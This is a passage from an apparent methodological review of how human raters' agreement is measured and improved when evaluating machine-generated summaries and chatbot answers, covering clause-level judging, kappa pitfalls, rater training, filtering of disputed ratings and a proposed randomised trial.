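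The researchers compared two methods on the same 120 summaries, which covered the plots of science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset and biomedical articles from PubMed. In the first method, three raters scored each whole summary for faithfulness, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a short scale for the articles. In the second, the researchers split each summary at conjunctions and punctuation, and three raters decided whether the source supported each piece, usually a clause. The score was the percentage of pieces that a rater judged to be supported.

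Krishna and colleagues measured agreement by the standard deviation of the raters' scores for the same summary, after converting everything to a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The raters therefore gave scores that were much closer together when they judged clauses. The two methods ranked the systems in the same order.

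But different people used each method. The whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier project. For the PubMed articles, the researchers hired new people to score whole summaries, because judging clauses might have influenced the original raters. Everyone who judged clauses had scored at least 85% on a test of finding planted errors, so the two groups may have differed in skill as well as in method. For PubMed, however, the instructions for both methods largely followed Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines, so both groups there used much the same definition.

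Unlike kappa, the standard deviation between raters also leaves out how much the summaries differ, so it doesn't show whether the raters could tell good summaries from bad ones.

Averaging can hide disagreement too. Suppose two raters each reject four of a summary's 20 clauses, with no overlap. Both scores are 80, so the standard deviation is zero, yet the raters disagree about eight clauses and kappa for the individual clauses is −0.25. The real raters agreed far more, with a Fleiss's kappa for single clauses of 0.74 on the stories and 0.53 on the articles. All three gave the same verdict on 82% and 74% of clauses, respectively. Without a matching kappa for whole summaries, we can't tell whether the clause method improved agreement by that measure.

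Krishna and colleagues also tested whether raters agree more when someone points them to the evidence. They planted errors in half of 100 SQuALITY summaries and highlighted the sentences in the story that were relevant to each clause. Raters were right 92% of the time with highlights chosen by hand and 93% of the time without highlights, while Fleiss's kappa was 0.63 with them and 0.71 without. The highlights sped up work on the first few clauses of each summary, but most raters still thought they needed to read the whole source. Finding the right passage was apparently not the main obstacle, at least for people who had time to read everything.

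### The same physicians with both methods

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of different raters. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' medical questions, three to each answer. Doctors had written a third of the answers and two language models the rest. The physicians rated whole answers and also up to six randomly chosen sentences from each, shown in context.

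| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into a yes/no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Agreement rose for correctness but fell sharply for relevance. A sentence of background may seem irrelevant on its own but be useful in the full answer. Judging whether an answer communicates risks often means noticing what it leaves out, which is hard to do one sentence at a time.

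The gain in agreement on correctness is less certain than it looks. The values are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of levels, so for a three-level scale it is always a third. A value of 0.90 therefore means raw agreement of about 93%. But physicians rated nearly all sentences correct, with average scores for the three groups of answers between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. If we treat these averages as the share of "correct" ratings, random pairing would give about 94% agreement. For whole answers, the same rough calculation gives 78%, compared with actual agreement of about 83%. An ordinary kappa might therefore show no improvement.

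The sentence method may still have made the ratings more valid. The doctors' answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated them whole, but 0.99 when physicians rated them sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians had marked down the whole answers for being shorter than the models'. If so, rating each sentence helped to separate accuracy from the amount of detail.

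### When raters count facts differently

A rater who judges claims separately has to know where one claim ends and the next begins. In *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries*, Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) let three general practitioners decide this. The doctors read ten clinical reports, each with a short human-written description and four machine-written ones. They counted the "medical facts" in every description, the facts each machine-written description shared with the human one, and the facts correct according to the report.

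The instructions stated that the definition of a medical fact was vague, and the doctors applied it very differently. In a sentence about an 83-year-old diabetic woman who came in asking for diabetic foot care, one doctor found two facts, another three and the third five. Krippendorff's alpha for the number of facts was only 0.25 for the human-written descriptions and 0.33 for the machine-written ones.

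Moramarco and colleagues then divided the counts by one another to get three scores:

| Score | Calculation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Shared facts / facts in the human description | 0.90 |
| Precision | Shared facts / facts in the machine-written description | 0.87 |
| Accuracy | Correct facts / facts in the machine-written description | 0.87 |

Agreement was high because a doctor who splits sentences finely usually does so in both the numerator and the denominator of recall. Three shared facts out of six and six out of twelve both give a recall of 50%. Uneven splitting changes the result, so a doctor who split the shared part into six facts but the missing part into only three would get 67%.

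The value for accuracy is weaker evidence than the other two. The doctors found only one false statement in the 40 machine-written descriptions, a claim that a patient's weight had "dropped from 201 pounds to 201 pounds". Nearly all of the variation in accuracy came from that description, so the 0.87 mostly reflects all three doctors spotting an obvious mistake.

They also rated coherence, which covered grammar and fluency, with an alpha of 0.40. About 92% of these ratings were at the top level, so the narrow spread again explains much of the low alpha.

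### The CiteBench scale as separate questions

Recall and accuracy suggest how to repair the CiteBench scale, which combines coverage and accuracy in the same levels. A stricter version could work like this:

1. Before the rating starts, one researcher lists the key points that the reference text makes about the cited papers. Every rater gets the same list, and nobody scores statements about the citing paper.
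2. For each point, the rater answers whether the output states it correctly.
3. The rater answers whether anything in the output contradicts the reference text, and copies out the words that do.
4. The rater answers whether the output makes any other claim about the cited papers that the reference text neither states nor implies.

Raters may use their knowledge of the field to understand technical terms, but not to add facts.

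Given the earlier invented reference text about Lee's German parser, a system might write: "Lee trained a parser on German news text and raised its accuracy by five points by adding word stems. It also worked well on social media posts, and Lee released it free of charge."

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did Lee train the parser on German news text? | Stated |
| Did word stems raise its accuracy by five points? | Stated |
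| Was the parser slow? | Not stated |
| Did it fail on social media posts? | Not stated |
| Does anything contradict the reference text? | Yes, "worked well on social media posts" |
| Is there any other added claim? | Yes, the free release |

On the original scale, this output would probably get a 3, or a 4 from a rater who considers the speed and the social media posts minor details. Its first sentence alone could also get a 3. With separate questions, both versions cover two of the four points, but only the longer one contains a contradiction.

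Lee's paper may well mention the free release, so the added claim is not necessarily an error. A rater could check the claim against the paper without changing the other answers. Researchers could then report consistency with the reference text and with the source text separately.

This version should reduce differences in strictness, because raters no longer decide how many missing details count as "a few". It would help less with similar outputs, and kappa for coverage could still be low if most of them cover few or none of the key points. The list also moves some of the judgment from the raters to the person who writes it. Two raters might agree perfectly when using a list that another researcher would consider badly chosen. Having two people independently write lists for a sample of reference texts would show how often they disagree about which points to include.

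### What strict ratings lose

Yes/no verdicts don't record how serious an error is. In a medical summary, a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong appointment day, as one unsupported claim. Krishna and colleagues gave every clause equal weight, though they acknowledge that some matter more. Researchers could give important clauses more weight, but they would then have to agree on which ones are important, and raters had much the same problem with "key" aspects.

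A single verdict on a long text is also very sensitive to small differences between raters. Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, all supported by the source, and two raters each wrongly reject 2% of claims at random. They agree about any one claim 96% of the time. But if one rejected claim is enough to fail the summary, each rater fails 33% of such summaries, and their verdicts differ on 44%.

Splitting the text avoids this but can miss errors in how the pieces relate. "The minister resigned" and "the police opened an investigation" may both be true, yet putting them in the wrong order could suggest that the investigation followed the resignation when the investigation actually caused it. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries for this reason. Krishna and colleagues preferred clauses because judging each one shows where an error is. A study could use both by asking raters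 to judge each clause and then say whether the whole text gives a false impression.

Smaller units usually take longer to judge. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took an average of 239 seconds to judge a whole answer and 460 seconds to judge it sentence by sentence. In Krishna and colleagues' test with planted errors, raters without highlights took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or almost 14 minutes for a 20-clause summary.

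Judging only some of the units saves time. Bologna and colleagues found that scores from three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with scores from six, at about half the cost. When Krishna and colleagues used only half the clauses, the ranking of summaries stayed similar, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. Sampling is riskier when errors are rare. If a summary has one false clause, a rater who sees a random half of the clauses has a 50% chance of not seeing it.

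## Rater training and discussion

Funkquist and colleagues suggested training the CiteBench raters as well as making the definition stricter. Training can help even if the scale's wording stays the same, because raters can learn from examples and feedback what a definition leaves out. But researchers who train raters often also let them discuss their scores, remove unreliable raters or drop disputed outputs. All of these can raise kappa, but only some of them improve raters' judgment.

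### What each step can fix

A typical training programme has five steps:

1. Raters read instructions that define each quality and each level of the scale.
2. They score practice examples and then see the correct scores.
3. They hold a calibration round, in which they independently score a small set of outputs and then meet to discuss their differences.
4. The researchers add the decisions from that meeting to the guidelines.
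5. The raters independently score new outputs that nobody has discussed.

Wang and colleagues gave about 200 raters guidelines with scored examples for HelpSteer, their first dataset of chatbot responses. They also checked the raters' English and had them take a short course that ended with 35 responses to score.

Good examples can help raters separate qualities they tend to confuse, such as correctness and coherence. The guidelines that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published with their second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, include a reply to a question about preventing and treating eczema. The reply attributes eczema to poor hygiene and a tainted soul, and recommends spiritual guidance. It should score 0 out of 4 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because it is clear but completely wrong.

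| Step | Cause of disagreement it can reduce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Different notions of the quality | Everyone learns whether omissions count |
| Scored practice | Different strictness, and some missed errors | A harsh rater sees that two small slips still earn a 4 |
| Calibration round | Different notions that the instructions did not anticipate | Two raters find that only one of them checks dates |
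| Revised guidelines | Ambiguous text | A new rule treats "printed in Paris" as "published in Paris" |
| Fresh scoring | None, but it tests whether the other steps worked | |

Training and discussion don't help if the outputs are too similar to tell apart. A rule for scoring ambiguous text makes raters agree without making the text any clearer. Practice can't teach raters enough chemistry to notice a wrong formula.

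### Evidence from personnel psychology

Psychologists have studied rater training for decades, mostly to improve managers' ratings of employees. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of earlier studies and distinguished four kinds of training:

- Rater error training warns people about habits such as leniency (scoring everyone too high) and the halo effect.
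- Performance dimension training explains the qualities that raters will have to judge.
- Behavioural observation training teaches people to notice and record what employees do.
- Frame-of-reference training gives raters a common standard for each quality, usually through practice ratings with feedback.

They looked at how training affected halo, leniency, and the accuracy of ratings and observation, but not agreement between raters. Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to scores set by experts, so it is nearer to validity than kappa is.

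Error training reduced the habits it targeted but did almost nothing for accuracy. A manager who has learned not to give everyone high scores may mark down people who deserved them. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), which covered more than four times as many studies as the 1994 review, concluded that frame-of-reference training does improve accuracy.

Agreement and accuracy can depend on different parts of rater training. In an experiment that tested those parts separately, practice ratings improved accuracy, especially with feedback. Teaching raters the correct standards increased their agreement but did not improve their accuracy further.

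Frame-of-reference training closely resembles scored practice on generated text, so these results are encouraging for CiteBench. They apply less well to errors that raters miss, because much of the difficulty in judging factual consistency is in comparing the text carefully with its source, and managers rating employees have no source text to check.

### Three stages of HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues published quadratic-weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 at three stages. The final dataset contains 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts. About 1,000 people in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Correctness and coherence had much the same definitions as in HelpSteer, so correctness included completeness. Consistency in CiteBench also included completeness, but HelpSteer2 raters judged correctness against the facts and the user's request.

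At least three people scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response. Each response had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about a fifth of the responses needed the extra two.

| Quality | Initial collection | After improvements | After dropping disputed responses | Rise in the last stage | Correlation with helpfulness |
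|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

The "improvements" combined several changes. The researchers and the company that supplied the raters clarified difficult cases, such as whether coherence should account for earlier turns of a conversation. Where more than three people had scored a response, they kept only the three closest sets of scores. The company had people review every rating at least twice and removed ratings from anyone it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Only the clarification is a form of training. Wang and colleagues did not measure its effect separately, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.472 to 0.715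 came from raters understanding correctness better.

The last rise came entirely from removing about 10% of the samples, those in which helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than two points. Such a filter should raise kappa most for helpfulness and the qualities most closely connected with it, and the last two columns of the table show this pattern. Correctness gained nearly as much as helpfulness, while complexity and verbosity hardly changed. Over the whole project, filtering excluded about half of all ratings.

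### How selection alone raises kappa

If five people answer a yes/no question about each output by tossing a coin, at least three of them will give the same answer each time. Keeping only the three closest answers would therefore always produce perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, even though the answers were random.

Selecting which ratings to keep can have a very large effect on kappa even when real raters have read the texts. The HelpSteer2 raters also judged which of the two responses to each prompt was better, on a scale from −3 (the first much better) to 3 (the second much better), with no zero. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.489 for these raw preferences. They then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three spanned more than two points, which raised kappa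 to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878, partly because removing the middle of a scale widens the spread of the remaining ratings.

The rise in agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 came from filtering out disputed examples, not from raters learning to agree. The filtering made sense for training reward models, which are programs that learn to score chatbot responses, because disputed examples can interfere with that training. But 0.489 is a much better guide to how well two people will agree on a new pair of responses. Papers tend to repeat the higher value. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a later and larger collection, lists 0.878 for the earlier data beside its own values of above 0.8.

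### Correctness and coherence in HelpSteer2

Correctness had a higher kappa than coherence at every stage. In the initial collection, kappa was 0.472 for correctness and 0.169 for coherence. CiteBench reported the reverse in a far smaller study, with the same coefficient and also on a five-level scale.

The spread of scores again explains much of the difference. In the final dataset, correctness averaged 2.96 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 1.27, while coherence averaged 3.64 with a standard deviation of 0.65. If these standard deviations describe individual scores, two raters typically differed by about 0.82 points on correctness and 0.69 on coherence (root mean square, as for CiteBench). If they instead describe averages of three raters' scores, which vary less, the typical difference was about 0.9 points on both qualities.

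Either way, raters' scores were no further apart on coherence than on correctness. Nearly all the responses were coherent, so raters had few differences in coherence to detect. The same calculation isn't possible for the earlier stages because Wang and colleagues published the spread only for the final data.

The high kappa for correctness may also partly reflect raters recording the same overall impression twice, since correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues think the scores were correlated because accuracy mattered more to helpfulness once nearly every response was clear, and both explanations could be true.

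### Scores that raters revise together

In SummEval, a study of news summaries, Fabbri and colleagues raised agreement by having three experts re-examine their largest disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha for the experts was 0.41 after the first round of scoring, lower than the 0.49 for crowd workers, and rose to 0.71 after the re-examination.

In this second round, if two experts' scores were within a point of each other and the third expert's was more than two points away from either of them, the third expert had to check that score. If no two scores were within a point of each other, all three experts looked again. The experts could see one another's first scores, which Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged might pull the new scores towards the average. They encouraged the experts to remain critical.

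Scores that experts revise after seeing another expert's score are no longer independent. Two experts may agree only because one deferred to the other, and the chance correction in kappa or alpha can't remove this effect.

A second round of scoring can correct real mistakes, but it can also raise agreement a great deal without changing how anyone reads. In the earlier example of ten outputs, a single four-point disagreement lowered kappa from 0.76 to 0.24, so revising that one score would have restored it to 0.76.

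The rule in SummEval also puts pressure on the person in the minority, who may be the only one to have noticed an error. Suppose a summary contains one serious false statement, and each of three experts has a 40% chance of noticing it. Exactly one will notice it 43% of the time, and exactly two will notice it 29% of the time, so an expert who disagrees with the other two is more often right than wrong. When only one expert has noticed the false statement, pointing it out can improve all three scores, but if that expert defers to the other two, the scores will agree even though they are wrong.

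By the end of this process, the experts agreed more on factual consistency than on the other three qualities. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares each SummEval expert with the median of the other two. Alpha was 0.75 for consistency and 0.42 for relevance, the lowest of the four. The scores are presumably the revised ones, so they can't show how well the experts would have agreed on their own.

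First-round scores, given before raters discuss them, are more informative than second-round scores. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024) reports alpha for both rounds. Three master's students who knew the field scored 416 summaries of product reviews, most of them machine-written, from 1 to 5. When two scores differed by two points or more, the students discussed them until all three were within one point.

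| Quality | Alpha, independent scores | Alpha, after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness to the reviews | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Fluency | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment consistency | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Agreement in the second column was bound to be higher, because the students had to continue until they had resolved every large disagreement. In the first column, agreement is higher for faithfulness than for fluency or coherence. Siledar and colleagues attribute this to raters being able to check faithfulness against the reviews. A narrow spread of scores doesn't obviously explain the difference, since 5 was the most common score for all three qualities. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with overall alpha rising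 from 0.70 to 0.86 between rounds and agreement on faithfulness among the highest in both.

In *OpinSummEval* (2023), another study of review summaries, raters could discuss problems with the guidelines and refine them between rounds. To avoid "false agreement", the researchers strictly forbade raters to consult each other about specific scores.

This is a better rule, but the study also made raters redo any batch with a kappa below 0.61, which could also inflate agreement. If a batch has a 30% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Scoring a new batch after the guidelines are final would avoid this inflation.

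### A calibration workshop with seven raters

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, compared the scores of seven graduate students in clinical psychology, before and after a workshop, with the correct scores agreed on by three experts. They wanted to know whether chatbots encourage people with mental health problems to rely on them instead of thinking for themselves. The students judged 20 features of the conversations, such as how directive a reply was and whether its empathy was accurate, using a scheme the experts had written.

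Each student gave up to 400 scores, attended a workshop on the disagreements, and then independently gave another 400. Six of the seven moved closer to the experts, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The seventh, already among the furthest from the experts, moved 0.9 points further away, and the researchers excluded this student from the main study.

| Raters | Match with experts before | Match with experts after | Gain |
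|---|---|---|---|
| The six who stayed | 74.2% | 78.8% | 4.6 points |
| All seven | 73.6% | 77.4% | 3.8 points |

The values for all seven students are a fairer estimate of the workshop's effect, because the researchers chose the six partly for having improved. Individual gains are uncertain, since chance could easily move one student's result by about six points even if all 400 scores were independent. Only two students clearly gained more than that. They had started near the bottom, at 71% and 68%, while the best student went from 81% to 83%.

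No group of students did both rounds without the workshop, so practice alone may account for some of the gain. The two rounds also used different conversations, according to the paper's appendix. This kept students from reusing remembered answers, but the later conversations may have been easier. Badawi and colleagues report quadratic-weighted kappa with the experts only for the second round, where it averaged about 0.66, so the change between rounds is unknown.

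A gain of four or five points is modest, but it has one advantage over the larger rises in SummEval and HelpSteer2: the students scored alone and were compared with an outside standard. The training was also fairly cheap. Introducing the students to the task and running the workshops cost $1,500, compared with about $6,500 for the main ratings.

### Groups that agree only with themselves

Discussion can increase agreement among the raters who take part without increasing their agreement with other raters. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) compares this process to common law, in which judges settle new cases by precedent and different countries end up with different rules. Two raters who settle hard cases together may likewise develop rules that another pair would not share.

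In one study, six pairs of researchers rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each quality had only a one-sentence definition, and each pair wrote its own guidelines. The members of each pair scored 50 replies separately, discussed them for half an hour, and tried again, aiming for an average linear-weighted kappa of 0.7.

Two pairs rescored the same 50 replies, in a new order, until they reached the target, and then moved on to new ones. Their agreement fell at first on the new replies, but they needed fewer attempts to recover. The other four pairs got new replies every time, and none reached 0.7. The successful pairs therefore probably agreed partly because they had settled how to score particular replies.

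Members of the same pair generally agreed with each other more than with members of other pairs because the pairs' guidelines differed. One pair judged information content by how specific a reply was, while another judged it by the number of sentences and whether the facts were correct. A long, vague reply could therefore score well with the second pair and badly with the first.

The differences survived when crowd workers used the guidelines. For the four pairs that always got new replies, average kappa between workers was:

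| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guidelines | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The choice of guidelines made little difference to appropriateness, which all the pairs had understood as whether a reply made sense in context. It mattered more for humanlikeness, where only some pairs had considered the preceding conversation. Even workers with the same guidelines agreed rather poorly. All of them had first reached an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a short pilot task, but this evidently didn't guarantee good agreement later.

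Fabbri and colleagues' data contain a more extreme case. Crowd workers agreed moderately with one another and the experts eventually agreed well with one another, but the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. Groups don't always diverge this much. In *Artemis* (2020), a study of which sentences belong in a summary, four people who had helped to design the guidelines and five separately trained raters selected sentences from the same ten documents, and kappa between the two groups was 0.43, a moderate level of agreement.

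Raters still need some rule for settling hard cases, and two research groups may have good reasons to choose different ones. Lee and colleagues recommend recording the discussions and publishing the rules, so that others can see, for example, that "information" partly meant the number of sentences. They acknowledge that this openness does not make the rules valid. It also doesn't show whether the written rules are complete, since the people who wrote them may share an understanding that they didn't write down. Researchers can test this by giving the guidelines to people who did not take part in the discussions.

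### A test on new raters

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *SHIJIANBENCH*, a study of chatbots that give investment advice. Two raters scored a pilot set of conversations separately, reviewed their disagreements, helped refine the guidelines, and repeated this until their agreement was stable. Two other people, who had not helped write the guidelines, then used the final version. Raters judged compliance with basic rules, such as never promising a profit, as yes or no, and scored the other qualities on three levels. All the values are quadratic-weighted kappa between the two raters in each pair.

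| Quality | Original raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance of the advice | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy of the advice | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Personalisation of the advice | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Logic of the simulated customer | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Realism of the simulated customer | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The new raters agreed on accuracy almost as much as the original pair did. The guidelines made accuracy unusually easy to check, because raters could use only the account and market data provided and were given a list of the conflicts that normally earned a zero. Agreement on personalisation fell from 0.93 to 0.74. Raters had to judge whether the customer's details had really changed the advice, and the original pair may have developed a shared sense of this that the guidelines did not fully convey.

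Another rule probably raised the agreement values for accuracy and personalisation. Advice that failed on compliance automatically scored zero on both. Raters agreed almost perfectly about compliance, so they also agreed on nearly all of these zeros, which widened the spread of scores.

The new raters agreed more than the original pair did on logic and realism, so outsiders don't necessarily do worse. But they scored only 30 conversations for these two qualities, and the rough method used for CiteBench gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.89 around the 0.78.

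Gong and colleagues report how well the new raters agreed with each other, but not how well they agreed with the original pair. Two pairs can each have a kappa of 0.9 while applying different standards, which is the problem Lee and colleagues found. Comparing the two pairs' scores for the same conversations would have tested for this with almost no extra work.

### A trial to separate training from wording

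None of these studies shows what training would have done for CiteBench, because each changed several things at once or had no untrained group for comparison. A trial could separate the effect of training from that of clearer wording by assigning raters at random to four conditions:

| | Original consistency scale | Stricter consistency scale |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without feedback | Neither remedy | Wording only |
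| Practice with feedback and a calibration round | Training only | Both remedies |

The trial might use 48 raters with a background in the field, 12 in each condition, all scoring the same 100 citation texts. The texts should range from very good to deliberately damaged, so that both readability and consistency vary widely. Both versions of the consistency scale should have five levels, because the number of levels affects kappa. The stricter version would include a definition of "key point" and a rule for scoring contradictions. All raters would use the same readability scale.

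Raters in all four conditions would spend the same amount of time on the same practice texts, so that a benefit of practice would not be mistaken for a benefit of feedback. Trained raters would see the correct scores and hold their calibration rounds in separate groups of three. The researchers could then compare raters from the same group with raters from different groups. A large difference would suggest local rules like those Lee and colleagues describe.

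Everyone would then score the 100 test texts without seeing anyone else's scores. The researchers would keep every rater and text in the main analysis, and report kappa, each rater's average score and the typical difference in points. A separate panel with plenty of time would list the errors in each text beforehand, so the trial could also measure how many errors each rater caught. If kappa rose but raters caught no more errors, training would have made the scores more reliable but no more valid.

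Suppose the average kappa for consistency came out like this:

| | Original scale | Stricter scale |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without feedback | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Practice with feedback and a calibration round | 0.38 | 0.55 |

In these invented results, wording alone adds 0.10 to kappa, training alone adds 0.08, and the two together add 0.25. That is 0.07 more than the sum of the separate gains, perhaps because feedback works better when a clear rule explains it. If the stricter scale gave 0.55 without any training, researchers could skip rater training. If training raised kappa for readability just as much, its benefit would be general rather than specific to consistency.

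The analysis would have to account for the training groups, because the results of three people who have discussed the same examples are not independent tests of the training.

Even a large trial could not test training without rules, because any feedback implies rules for scoring. If the correct score for a practice text is 2 because it contradicts the reference text, raters learn that contradictions are serious, whether or not the scale mentions them. The trial would therefore compare rules that raters read with rules that they infer from examples.
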